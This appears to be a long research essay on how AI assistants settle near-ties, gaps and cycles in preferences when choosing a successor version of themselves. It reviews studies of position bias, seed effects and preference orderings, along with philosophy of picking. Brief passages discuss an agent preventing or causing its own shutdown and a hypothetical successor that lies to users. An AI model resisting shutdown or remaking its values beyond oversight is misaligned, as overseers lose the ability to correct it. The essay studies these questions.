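Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of its place in a list. Buchanan and Foster measured it in twelve models by asking them to choose between investment portfolios. In one test, the two portfolios had the same expected return and risk, so an unbiased model would have given each label half the probability. Qwen 3 (14B), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all put more than 99% on one label, on average. Llama 3.1 (8B) was the most balanced, at about 58%. Six of the seven open-weight models favoured the first option. Replacing the letter labels with random ones made no meaningful difference, which suggests the models were not just drawn to the letter A.

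The bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, since the investor ends up with the same thing either way. To see when it matters, Buchanan and Foster showed the open-weight models pairs of different portfolios in both orders, and counted how often a model took the same position both times:

- When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons.
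- When one had a higher return but also a higher risk, it happened 14% of the time.
- When the two were equally good according to the model's estimated attitude to risk, it happened 42% of the time.

This is how a standing tie-breaker should behave. The bias is always present in the scores, but it affects the choice only when the preference is weak.

Let d be the part of the gap that reflects the assistant's preference for A over B, and let p be the bonus for being listed first. The gap in A's favour is d + p when A is listed first and d − p when B is. At temperature 0, if p is larger than the absolute value of d, the assistant picks the version listed first, whichever it is. Suppose d is 0.02 and p is 0.38, which is about the average bonus for Ministral 3 (8B), one of the models. A then leads by 0.40 when it is listed first, and B leads by 0.36 when B is. At temperature 1, the assistant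 has a 60% chance of picking A when A is listed first and a 41% chance when B is.

A rounding error of 0.03 can't reverse either of those leads. The assistant may be almost indifferent between A and B, but the position bonus has already pushed its model's scores for them well apart. A strong standing tie-breaker can therefore leave few choices for transient ones to decide. Real ties are also hard to construct. In the experiment's third group, the models still showed an average preference of 1.8 score units, after correction for position, between portfolios that were supposed to be equal. This helps explain why position settled only 42% of those choices.

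Asking a model to reason first did not reduce the bias. Buchanan and Foster had four of the smaller models explain their thinking before choosing. The bias grew in three of them, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 (8B), and changed direction in the fourth. Reasoning generally made the models respond more strongly to the portfolios too, but in all four the bias grew by a larger factor. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the explanations may rationalise the bias. These models were small and not built for extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for stronger models built for it.

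The version that position bias favours depends on the order in which the program lists the options. If a model tends to pick the first option, it will favour keeping the present version when that is always listed first, and replacing it when the newest version is listed first. If the program shuffles the list each time, the model still tends to pick the first option, but the version this favours can change from run to run.

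The other available options can also affect the choice. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two, the odds of choosing one of those two over the other changed in every model. By analogy, adding D, the version that lies to users, to the assistant's options could change its odds of picking A over B, even if it would never pick D.

### What a training seed can settle

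Developers usually start training from random weights and show the model its data in a random order. A seed determines both. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds can match on everything their developers test and still differ elsewhere.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on facts about the locations of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final training losses (a measure of prediction error) were all within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then taught each model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting pairs of cities. Each training example used either four cities in the Americas or four cities elsewhere, never a mixture. The models' accuracy on mixtures ranged from 7% to 50%.

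Success on the familiar kind of problem did little to predict success on mixtures, because models that failed on mixtures did just as well on it as models that succeeded. Changing the seed usually mattered much less in the second stage of training than in the first.

Two other experiments suggest that a seed can select between distinct outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that learned to add were tested on longer numbers than they had trained on, and the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), some small models that failed to find the intended rule learned a consistent alternative. The second result is closer to an undetermined choice, because the training examples allowed more than one rule and the random details of the run determined which one the model learned.

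There is also some evidence that the seed affects behaviour that matters more directly for safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, five copies of a small Llama model given the same further training had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes three reinforcement-learning runs in which one behavioural effect measured 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so even its direction depended on the seed.

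But the random seed may have only a modest effect on values. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested how far three models came to agree with Democratic positions after several kinds of training. The agreement scores typically varied by 0.012 to 0.076 across three seeds. Model size may matter too. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. The sevenfold range in Yang and Park's small models therefore may not apply to the largest systems.

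However, even a modest effect could decide a near-tie. Two training runs might produce assistants that agree about almost everything, including that D is unacceptable, while one gives A a lead of 0.1 over B and the other gives B the same lead. The difference between runs is a transient tie-breaker before training, because another run could turn out differently, but it becomes a standing tie-breaker for all users once the developer releases one of the models.

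### From the reply to the running version

The program still has to turn the assistant's reply into an action. Suppose the reply is "A and B are about equally good, but I'd go with B." A program that picks the first version named will keep A, while one that picks the last will install B. The layer that reads the reply, as Hydari and Iqbal describe it, also includes format checks, retries, fallback rules and time limits, any of which can change what the agent does.

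These rules can easily outweigh a small gap in the scores. When Buchanan and Foster asked for a one-letter answer, Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that were not among the listed options. Suppose the assistant does the same, and its program keeps A whenever it can't read the answer. If A has a 50.5% chance among readable answers, its overall chance is about 63% (0.75 × 50.5% + 25%). If the program instead asks again until it can read the answer, A's chance is 50.5%.

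The number of times the program asks can matter even more. Suppose it asks the assistant every night, installs B the first time the answer is B, and then stops asking. If each answer is an independent draw with a 50.5% chance of A, the assistant leans very slightly towards A but has only about a one in 900 chance of still running it after ten nights.

Outside tools add more variation. If the program tests both versions on live conversations before asking, the results will depend partly on which users turn up. A developer can save the results and replay them, which makes the decision easier to reproduce but also bases it on one accidental sample of users.

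The table below sorts these details by how they behave once a particular model is in use. The developer trains the model, the provider runs it on servers, and the operator writes the prompt and the surrounding program. One company may do all three, and an assistant that can edit its own prompt or program could do much of the operator's work.

| Detail | Type | Who could control it |
|---|---|---|
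| Random draw of a token | Transient | The operator, by setting the temperature and, where the provider allows it, the seed |
| Rounding differences due to batch size | Transient | The provider, by using software that adds in a fixed order |
| Shuffled order of options | Transient | The operator, by fixing the order or asking in every order |
| Live test results and tool responses | Transient | The operator, by saving and replaying them |
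| Fixed order of additions | Standing | The provider |
| Fixed order of options, and which options are on the menu | Standing | The operator |
| Position bias | Standing | The developer, through further training; the operator can offset it by asking in both orders |
| Quirks due to the training seed | Standing | The developer, by training several models and choosing among them, though the usual tests may not reveal the differences |
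| Rules for reading replies, retrying and falling back on a default | Standing | The operator |
| How often the program asks | Standing | The operator |

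## Telling a tie from a weak or divided preference

Suppose an operator asks the assistant 1,000 times whether to run version A or version B, and it answers A 600 times. The assistant may be indifferent between the versions, or have a preferential gap, while some detail of its set-up makes it answer A more often. It may weakly prefer A, with noise producing the other 400 answers. Or it may switch between several consistent orderings of the versions, with 60% of its answers coming from orderings that put A above B.

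If the assistant weakly prefers A, the operator can ask repeatedly and take the majority answer, which will usually be A. If the assistant is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences, the majority answer only shows which option the tie-breaker favors. If it switches between preference orderings, the majority answer depends on how often each one comes up, which may be determined by something other than preference.

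### What each explanation predicts

Most tests start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every option a score and makes the choice between two options depend on the difference between their scores. Researchers often add a position term, p, for the bonus that an option gets from being listed first. If θ_A and θ_B are the scores of A and B, the model then has the same form as the softmax formula at temperature 1:

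P(A, when A comes first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B + p)))

When B comes first, p is subtracted instead of added.

Asking in both orders separates the preference from the position bonus. In the earlier example, the assistant picked A 60% of the time when A came first and 41% when B came first. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance to B's), these are about 0.40 and −0.36. The position bonus is half their difference, 0.38, and A's lead is their average, 0.02.

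A lead of 0.02 is hard to tell from zero. Without a position bonus, it would give A 50.5% of the answers, and the operator would need about 40,000 answers for the extra half percentage point to equal two standard errors. An operator who can read the model's token scores doesn't need to sample, but rounding errors in those scores can be larger than 0.02.

The small-improvement test is needed to distinguish indifference from a gap, because both should produce a roughly even split once swapping the order cancels out the position bonus. Suppose the assistant picks B+, which is B with the spelling mistake corrected, over B 90% of the time. If it is indifferent between A and B, they have the same score, so it should also pick B+ over A 90% of the time. If it has a gap, it should pick B+ over A only about half the time.

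An assistant that switches between orderings can look as if it has a gap in its preferences. Suppose half its answers come from an ordering that puts candour first and ranks both B+ and B above A, and half come from one that puts kindness first and ranks A above both. Both orderings rank B+ above B, but correcting B's spelling to get B+ still leaves the assistant choosing A half the time.

| Explanation | A against B, same order every time | A against B, both orders combined | B+ against A, if B+ beats B 90% of the time |
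|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Depends on the position bonus | Even | B+ wins 90% |
| Gap | Depends on the position bonus and other details | About even, unless another detail leans one way | About even |
| Weak preference for A, plus noise | Depends on A's lead and the position bonus | A slightly ahead | B+ wins slightly less than 90% |
| Orderings that take turns | Depends on how often each ordering comes up, and on any position bonus | A wins as often as an ordering that favours it comes up | Little change from B against A, if each ordering puts A and B far apart |

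The operator could ask several questions in one run to distinguish a gap from an ordering that changes between runs. Suppose the assistant always prefers B+ to B but picks at random whenever A is involved. In a quarter of runs, it will pick B over A and A over B+, which forms a cycle with its preference for B+ over B. An assistant that kept one ordering for the whole run would never do this. However, a model that can see its earlier answers may stick to them, so consistency within a conversation is only weak evidence of an ordering.

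Comparing B+ with B also helps check whether the assistant noticed the improvement. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* describes a hypothetical robot whose sweetness sensor registers sugar only in steps of ten grains, and not quite reliably, so 12 grains may sometimes give a reading of 0 and 8 grains a reading of 1. Such a robot could miss a small improvement without having any gap in its preferences. Likewise, an assistant may treat B+ and A alike because it overlooked the spelling correction. If it reliably picks B+ over B, it has noticed the correction.

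Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, give an example that combines a swap with an improvement. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently took the money when the offer rose to $10,000, and the car when the offer fell to $1,000. They interpret "always pick A" as expressing indifference, and find that treating such answers as a 50–50 split makes the rest of a model's choices easier to predict. This is good evidence that position decided the answer where the preference was weak. But the changes in the offer were too large to distinguish indifference from a gap, since GPT-4o could have given the same answers if it had a gap between the car and every sum from $2,000 to $8,000. A smaller change, such as an offer of $3,010, would have been more informative.

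### Letting the model decline to choose

One option is to let the assistant say that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing two values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral. A forced choice would have turned all of these into apparent preferences.

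The neutral answers seem to be informative. When Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values using only the comparisons in which a model chose one value over the other, the ranking usually agreed better with the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But "depends" could mean either that there is a gap in the model's preferences or that it would have a clear preference if it were given more detail about the situation.

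In other tests, models give almost no neutral answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models choosing between patients could opt for a coin flip, but did so far less often than people. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences and asked them to compare options that those preferences left open. On one task, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", even though they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer.

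How readily a model reports having no preference varies greatly with the model and the task. If the assistant says that A and B are equal, that answer is behavioral evidence like any other, and it needs checking against what the assistant does when the order is changed or one version is improved.

### How consistent orderings can produce a cycle

The assistant's three considerations can produce a cycle by taking turns as well as by voting. If kindness, candour and caution each determine the choice in a third of runs, with the same rankings as before, the result is the Condorcet example from voting theory, with runs in place of voters.

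| Ordering in force | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness: A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Candour: B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Caution: C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority over many runs | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

Every run is consistent, but the combined record shows a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. An operator who saw only the totals could wrongly conclude that the assistant has circular preferences.

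No set of Bradley-Terry scores can produce this record. Under the model, if an agent picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, then it picks X over Z at least as often as the larger of those two figures. This property, called strong stochastic transitivity, holds because X's score lead over Z is the sum of its lead over Y and Y's lead over Z. In the Condorcet example, A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C two-thirds of the time, so A should beat C at least two-thirds of the time, but it does so only one-third of the time.

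But strong stochastic transitivity can fail without a cycle or several orderings. Suppose the assistant picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 90%, but the majorities still give the ordering A, B, C. Perhaps C's description is vague, which makes comparisons with it noisier. A gap in the assistant's preferences can also cause a failure. If the assistant picks B+ over B 90% of the time but picks A half the time against either one, strong stochastic transitivity fails because B+ should beat A at least 90% of the time.

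A separate test checks whether a mixture of orderings could explain the record. A single ordering can include at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C, and C over A, since all three would form a cycle. So if the assistant's answers come from a mixture of orderings, the probabilities of those three choices add up to at most 2. The Condorcet example reaches exactly 2. If the assistant made each choice 90% of the time, the total would be 2.7, and no mixture could account for it.

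### How many orderings does a model have?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, each with 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders, with four wordings of the instructions and random letters as labels.

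Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single noisy ordering could explain the choices. They ranked the items by average win rate, measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared the shortfall with that in 1,000 simulated data sets. In the simulations, an item's chance of winning depended only on its average win rate minus its rival's, and never fell as that difference grew. They rejected a single noisy ordering in nearly all cases, and the excess inconsistency remained when they examined one wording and one order at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

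The test assumes the same kind of noise in every comparison, so gaps or uneven noise could also have caused rejections. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, similarly warn that rejecting a single-score model makes cycles likely but does not prove they exist. They divide the data into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part, and cycles appear when the cyclic part dominates.

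Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, in which each choice begins with a random draw of one ordering. With a probability specific to that ordering, the choice is then made by a fair coin toss. Otherwise, it follows the Bradley-Terry formula using that ordering's scores. The mixture usually predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

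The effective number of orderings summarises each mixture. It is 1 if a single ordering accounts for every choice and 3 if three orderings are equally common. For the human answers to the moral dilemmas, three orderings had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so the effective number was 2.57. The most common ordering gave priority to sparing children and pregnant women, and the second most common gave priority to sparing high-status people such as doctors and executives.

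| Respondent | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
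| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

*The fitting procedure converged poorly, so these figures are less reliable.*

The largest numbers may be unreliable even where the fit converged. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, and in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five. A number near the maximum could mean that the model's choices have little structure of this kind.

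Gemma 4 31B has an effective number of 1.00 on the moral dilemmas, but its answers still failed the test for a single noisy ordering, under every wording and in both orders. The same is true of OLMo 3 7B on half-lives. A mixture of orderings can't explain the inconsistency in these cases, but gaps or uneven noise might.

A model can also produce several orderings without having several sets of values. Ranking cities by population has a right answer, yet four of the seven models had an effective number above 2 on that task. DeepSeek-R1's most common ordering put Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two of its other orderings put it third. The assistant's rankings will also alternate if it sometimes expects users to do well under version B and sometimes badly, although better evidence could settle which expectation is right.

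Chawla and colleagues say that the models behave "as if" they had these orderings but make no claim about the internal mechanism. They also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings and that nobody has checked the orderings independently, for example against the models' internal activity.

### A stricter test, and the effect of averaging

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less support for mixtures. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation, such as disloyalty and physical harm, at six levels of severity. They took the probability of each choice directly from the models' first-token scores. Separating the results by model, severity and order of presentation gave 60 sets of choices. A mixture of orderings fitted only 13 of these sets, while a single ordering,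 followed at least half the time in every pair, fitted 36.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations where there was no ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. At one level of severity, Grok 4.1 rated physical harm the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. Within each order, its choices were consistent enough to give a ranking. If such a model alternates between preference orderings, the order of the options may determine which one it uses.

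Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six levels of severity. After averaging, four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not fitted a mixture in any of its 12 separate sets. This is possible because sets that don't fit a mixture can still average to one that does. If every set fits a mixture, the average always will too.

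This may partly explain why the two studies differ. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to choices pooled over wordings and orders, so some of the orderings they found could be effects of the prompt. The models also differed, and Wasson and colleagues used only models with reasoning switched off. Together, the studies show that a single noisy ordering is a poor general description of these models, but they don't establish that a few stable orderings produce the inconsistency.

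### Do more capable models have fewer cycles?

Mazeika and colleagues reported early evidence that larger models have consistent preferences. They had 23 models compare pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The share of triples that formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% in the largest. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. They averaged over both option orders, which Wasson and colleagues showed can conceal inconsistency. But averaging coin tosses would not have brought the figure close to 1%, so the larger models must have had some tendency to rank the events.

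These were choices about hypothetical events, with nothing following from the answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten providers perform the task they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks and started work. (The researchers cut it off after 300 tokens, but it made its choice without knowing that.)

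Preference cycles became rarer as models' scores on a general capability index rose (correlation −0.67), and preferences became stronger (correlation 0.51). The trends were similar on six other measures of capability.

Position bias accounts for some of this. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of each pair and counted cycles in the raw choices. If a model always took the first option, the shuffle would have decided every choice, and about a quarter of triples would have formed cycles. They therefore repeated the analysis without the models biased enough to choose one position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. On the questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models, and the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could be due to chance. On the professional tasks, only 13 models remained and the correlation was −0.25, too weak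 to distinguish from zero.

Wang and colleagues consider the figures for all 20 models more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe behaviour. But an assistant whose cycles come from position bias may have only ties or weak preferences that the order of the options overrides, rather than circular preferences. Asking in both orders would remove many of its cycles, while an assistant with truly circular preferences would still show cycles.

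Reasoning models had less position bias. On the professional tasks, a reasoning model with the average bias would choose the option in its favored position about 64% of the time when the options were equal, compared with 92% for a model without reasoning. The reasoning models also tended to be more capable, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

The evidence therefore gives moderate reason to expect that, over a fixed list of varied options, more capable models will have fewer preference cycles and fewer choices that depend on the order of the options. It is less informative about gaps in their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but they acknowledge that decisive answers could still be arbitrary. Buchanan and Foster found that most of their models scored almost perfectly on completeness, but a model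 with a high score would not necessarily treat two identical portfolios alike.

### Why successors may be an exception

A self-modifying agent can write its own candidates, discard the ones that are clearly worse, and write more like the rest, rather than choosing from a fixed list of varied options. Suppose the assistant's drafts have scores spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. With ten drafts, the best two will be about 0.09 apart on average, and with 1,000 they will be about 0.001 apart. Greater capability could therefore sharpen the assistant's preferences while also bringing its top options closer together. Which of the top two it picks matters little if the scores capture everything it cares about, but may matter a lot if it has a preferential gap between them, because the two versions may then differ greatly.

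Choosing between A, B and C also means ranking the values the assistant would normally use to choose, so learning more about the world might not settle the choice.

Mazeika and colleagues asked how models valued futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. In larger models, the stronger the existing preference, the more the model tended to dislike the reversal. This suggests that a capable assistant would firmly reject D, the version that lies to users. But B and C need not reverse any preference, because they rank candour, kindness and caution, which version A leaves unranked. An assistant could be strongly attached to its existing values and still have no preference between B and C.

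Designers may also want an agent's preferences to leave some choices open. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Thornley's argument that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its own shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying active, and will try to cause it if it thinks shutting down would do more good. One way to avoid both is to train the agent to have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. If the training succeeded and the agent's successors inherited the trait, greater capability alone would not remove it.

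## Whether a verdict settled by mechanism is the agent's own

Suppose testing has convinced the assistant that versions B and C are both better than A. It has a preferential gap between B and C, because B puts candour above kindness while C puts caution above both. When asked which version to install, the assistant answers "B" only because the prompt listed B first. Is that verdict the assistant's own?

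Here is an argument that it wasn't:

1. A verdict is an agent's own only if the agent's preferences or reasons explain it.
2. In an undetermined choice, the agent's preferences and reasons do not explain why it took B rather than C.
3. So taking B rather than C was not the agent's own verdict.

The second premise is close to true by definition, but it covers less than it seems to. The assistant's preferences explain why it ended up with either B or C, since it preferred not to keep A and would never have installed D, the version that lies to users. They leave only the comparison between B and C unexplained, so the conclusion applies only to that comparison. The assistant did decide to replace A, but it did not decide to put caution second. How much this matters depends on how B and C differ, and it would be trivial if they differed only in punctuation.

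Cyclic preferences need different treatment. If the assistant prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and ends up with B, its preferences explain why it took B rather than C. But they count against taking B rather than A, so its stopping at B still needs an explanation.

The premise that a verdict is an agent's own only if its preferences or reasons explain it is more controversial. Some philosophers and economists would say that whatever a system is disposed to do is its own verdict. Others would count a verdict that the agent's preferences don't explain as its own if the agent endorsed the method beforehand or commits itself to the result. The remaining option is to accept the premise and say that the assistant merely picked.

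### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser introduced the distinction between picking and choosing in a 1977 essay. By their definition, quoted in Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, an agent chooses when its selection is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the options, and picks when its preferences are symmetrical, as with identical cans on a supermarket shelf.

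Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, defends picking as rational in three cases. The first is the supermarket can. In the second, treasure lies behind one of two doors that look the same, so the outcomes differ enormously but the picker has nothing to go on. In the third, a traveller could find reasons to prefer one hotel to another, but books one at random because comparing them would take too long.

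The assistant's case differs from all of these because the assistant knows how B and C differ and cares about the differences, but still has no preference between them. Philosophers disagree about whether picking is appropriate here. Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices*, reserves the word "picking" for options that are exactly equally good. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) observes that picking arbitrarily seems wrong in a hard case, and argues that an agent can have a reason to choose that comes from the choice itself and not from any of the options. The assistant might have such a reason to think hard about B and C, even if nothing about either version favours it over the other.

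In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (2014), the political theorist Peter Stone distinguishes four things an agent can do when its reasons fail to single out an option: picking, randomising, deferring and judging. The assistant would be picking if it took B because B came first, and randomising if it held a lottery. It would be deferring if it left the matter to its operator, and judging if it followed a hunch about B that it couldn't put into words.

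Choosing by sampling a token is closer to picking than to randomising, because the assistant never set up a lottery. In *The Concept of Picking* (2011), Stone separates picking from formal lotteries and describes the picker as falling back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons". A language model's hunches are harder to classify. If the model's scores favour B because they respond to something good about B that the model can't describe, the choice may not have been undetermined.

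### Decisions that change the judge

Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* is about very big personal decisions, such as Edward VIII's abdication. In opting, the decision changes the core of the person's beliefs and values, it cannot be undone, and the person knows both. The rejected option also keeps a "shadow presence", meaning the person goes on measuring their life against it.

These decisions are hard to make rationally because a rational action is one that best serves the agent's desires, given its beliefs. Opting replaces those beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls the agent's rationality base, with new ones that the agent can't know in advance. In one of Ullmann-Margalit's examples, retold by Chang, a man doesn't want to become the boring type who has children. He then has a child, becomes boring in just the way he feared, and is happy about it.

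Adopting B resembles opting, but the assistant can read B's instructions, so it knows more about its future values than the man did. The operator can also save a copy of A and restore it in seconds. But Ullmann-Margalit points out that going back may not really be possible for someone whose core has changed. If B decides whether to go back, A will return only if B prefers that.

Ullmann-Margalit suggests dividing a big step into smaller, reversible ones, as couples do when they live together before marrying. The assistant could run B for a week, with A set to return automatically. The risk is drifting, Ullmann-Margalit's term for making a series of small decisions without noticing that together they amount to a big one. GPT-4o's long run of prompt rewrites in Stroganov's experiment may have been drifting.

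Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, doubts that such decisions are a special problem for standard theories of rational choice. A person can decide by their present preferences, after taking into account what they expect to prefer later. Everitt and colleagues' safe agents do something similar when they score the future by their current utility function. This is a good answer when present preferences rank the options, but it doesn't help the assistant choose between B and C, which its present preferences don't rank.

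So the assistant is picking and, more or less, opting at the same time. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser thought people might do this too. Near the end of their essay, in a passage Ben-Menahem quotes, they suggest that picking may underlie "the very core of our being what we are". Ullmann-Margalit later argued that picking must play this role, because nobody can justify their most basic standards by appealing to those standards, just as nobody can prove the axioms of a deductive system within it.

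Ben-Menahem objects that people's values don't form a deductive system. People who lose faith in communism, for example, usually begin with results they dislike and only then question the principles. Version B could come to doubt its ranking of candour over kindness after seeing how that ranking affects users. Even a picked value can therefore be rationally criticised later, although this doesn't supply a reason for having picked it.

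### The agent as mechanism

Revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, identifies an agent's preferences from its choices. Similarly, dispositional theories of mind hold that to prefer B to C is, roughly, to be disposed to take B when both are available. On a simple version of either view, B was the assistant's verdict because the assistant took B, and it had no hidden preference that the mechanism could have overridden.

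This view is right that a verdict can be the agent's own even if a mechanism caused it. The assistant consists of weights, scores and a sampling step, and these produce its best-reasoned decisions too.

But the assistant would have taken C if C had been listed first. Either its preference reverses whenever someone reorders the list, or it prefers whichever option comes first. The second description sounds better, but a real preference for the first position would presumably show up elsewhere, just as someone who prefers aisle seats will pay a little extra for one. If the assistant would not give up any checking time to have its favourite version listed first, and would disregard the order once someone pointed it out, it has a habit of choosing the first option rather than a preference for it.

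The most serious objection is that the simple view leaves no room for mistakes. If anything the system does is its verdict, then so is the result of a hardware fault. A defender could count only what the system does when it is working normally, but would then need to say what "normally" means.

### Which outputs count

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He asks what makes it true that someone who uses the "+" sign means addition, rather than "quaddition", a made-up operation that agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The person's dispositions can't settle which operation they mean, because people are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums.

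Kripke argues that a physical machine alone doesn't settle which operation it follows, even though we can observe its outputs, because real machines break down. Wires melt and gears slip, and which outputs count as errors depends on the program the designer had in mind. One designer might even want to make use of slipping gears, so the same movement could be a malfunction in one machine and correct in another.

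When a particle of radiation flips a bit in a computer's memory, for example, engineers normally call it an error. But some random number generators use radioactive decay on purpose, because its particles arrive at unpredictable times.

Judged by the designer's intentions, a sampled token is not a malfunction, since the developers put the sampling step there. However, a system can work as designed without expressing a preference. A designer may include a random draw because the system has to pick something even when the scores are close. The designer's intentions are a harder standard to apply to a self-modifying agent, because after a few rounds of changes, the designer of its current program may be one of its own earlier versions.

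In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a related result about separating what an agent wants from how it acts on those wants. They represent wants by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation. A planner p is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. A pair (p, R) fits the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

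Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner returns π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So knowing what an agent would do in every possible situation does not rule out any reward function.

The assistant's habit of taking the first option, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

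- It has no preference between B and C, and its planner takes whichever comes first.
- It wants whichever version comes first, and is perfect at getting what it wants.
- It wants whichever version comes last, and always does the opposite of what it wants.

Asking more questions can't separate them, because they make the same prediction for every prompt.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest description, and the paper's main contribution is to show that this doesn't work. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program, so the perverse third description is about as simple as the second. Worse, the simplest descriptions include useless ones, such as an agent that wants nothing and just follows π. A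 sensible account of a person's values and biases is likely to be more complicated than these. (The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the favoured description happens to be short.)

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which nobody can derive from observation alone. People share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

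Their result concerns behaviour, but developers of language models can also look inside the network. If they found that one part of the assistant's network tracked list position while another responded to the descriptions of B and C, that would be good evidence for the first description. But they would still be assuming that the preferences are in the part that responds to the descriptions.

One reasonable assumption is that a factor belongs to an agent's preferences only if it depends on what the options are like and the agent would keep relying on it after learning of its influence. Candour passes this test, but an option's position in a list does not. The test is less useful for a system that will defend any factor pointed out to it, and anyone who counts habits as preferences can reject the test without contradicting the evidence.

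### Endorsing the method in advance

Before seeing the prompt, the assistant could also adopt the rule that it takes the first version listed when it has no preference. It could then give that rule as its reason for taking B.

In *When Reasons Run Out*, Kay develops a position of this kind in detail, then rejects it in favour of another. Kay imagines someone who thinks that liking yellow is no real reason to wear it, but who treats it as a reason when nothing else settles what to wear. The policy is worth having because it keeps them from getting stuck. Tossing a coin, or committing in advance to the leftmost flavour of ice cream, would do the same.

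One objection is that the agent must also decide which rule to use. Philosophy Talk's *Making Decisions* raises the general problem that if a choice needs an explanation, so does the choice of how to make it. If the assistant had no reason to adopt "take the first" rather than "take the last", then an arbitrary choice between those rules still settled the matter. A fair coin is better because it favours neither version and the assistant can have good reasons for tossing it.

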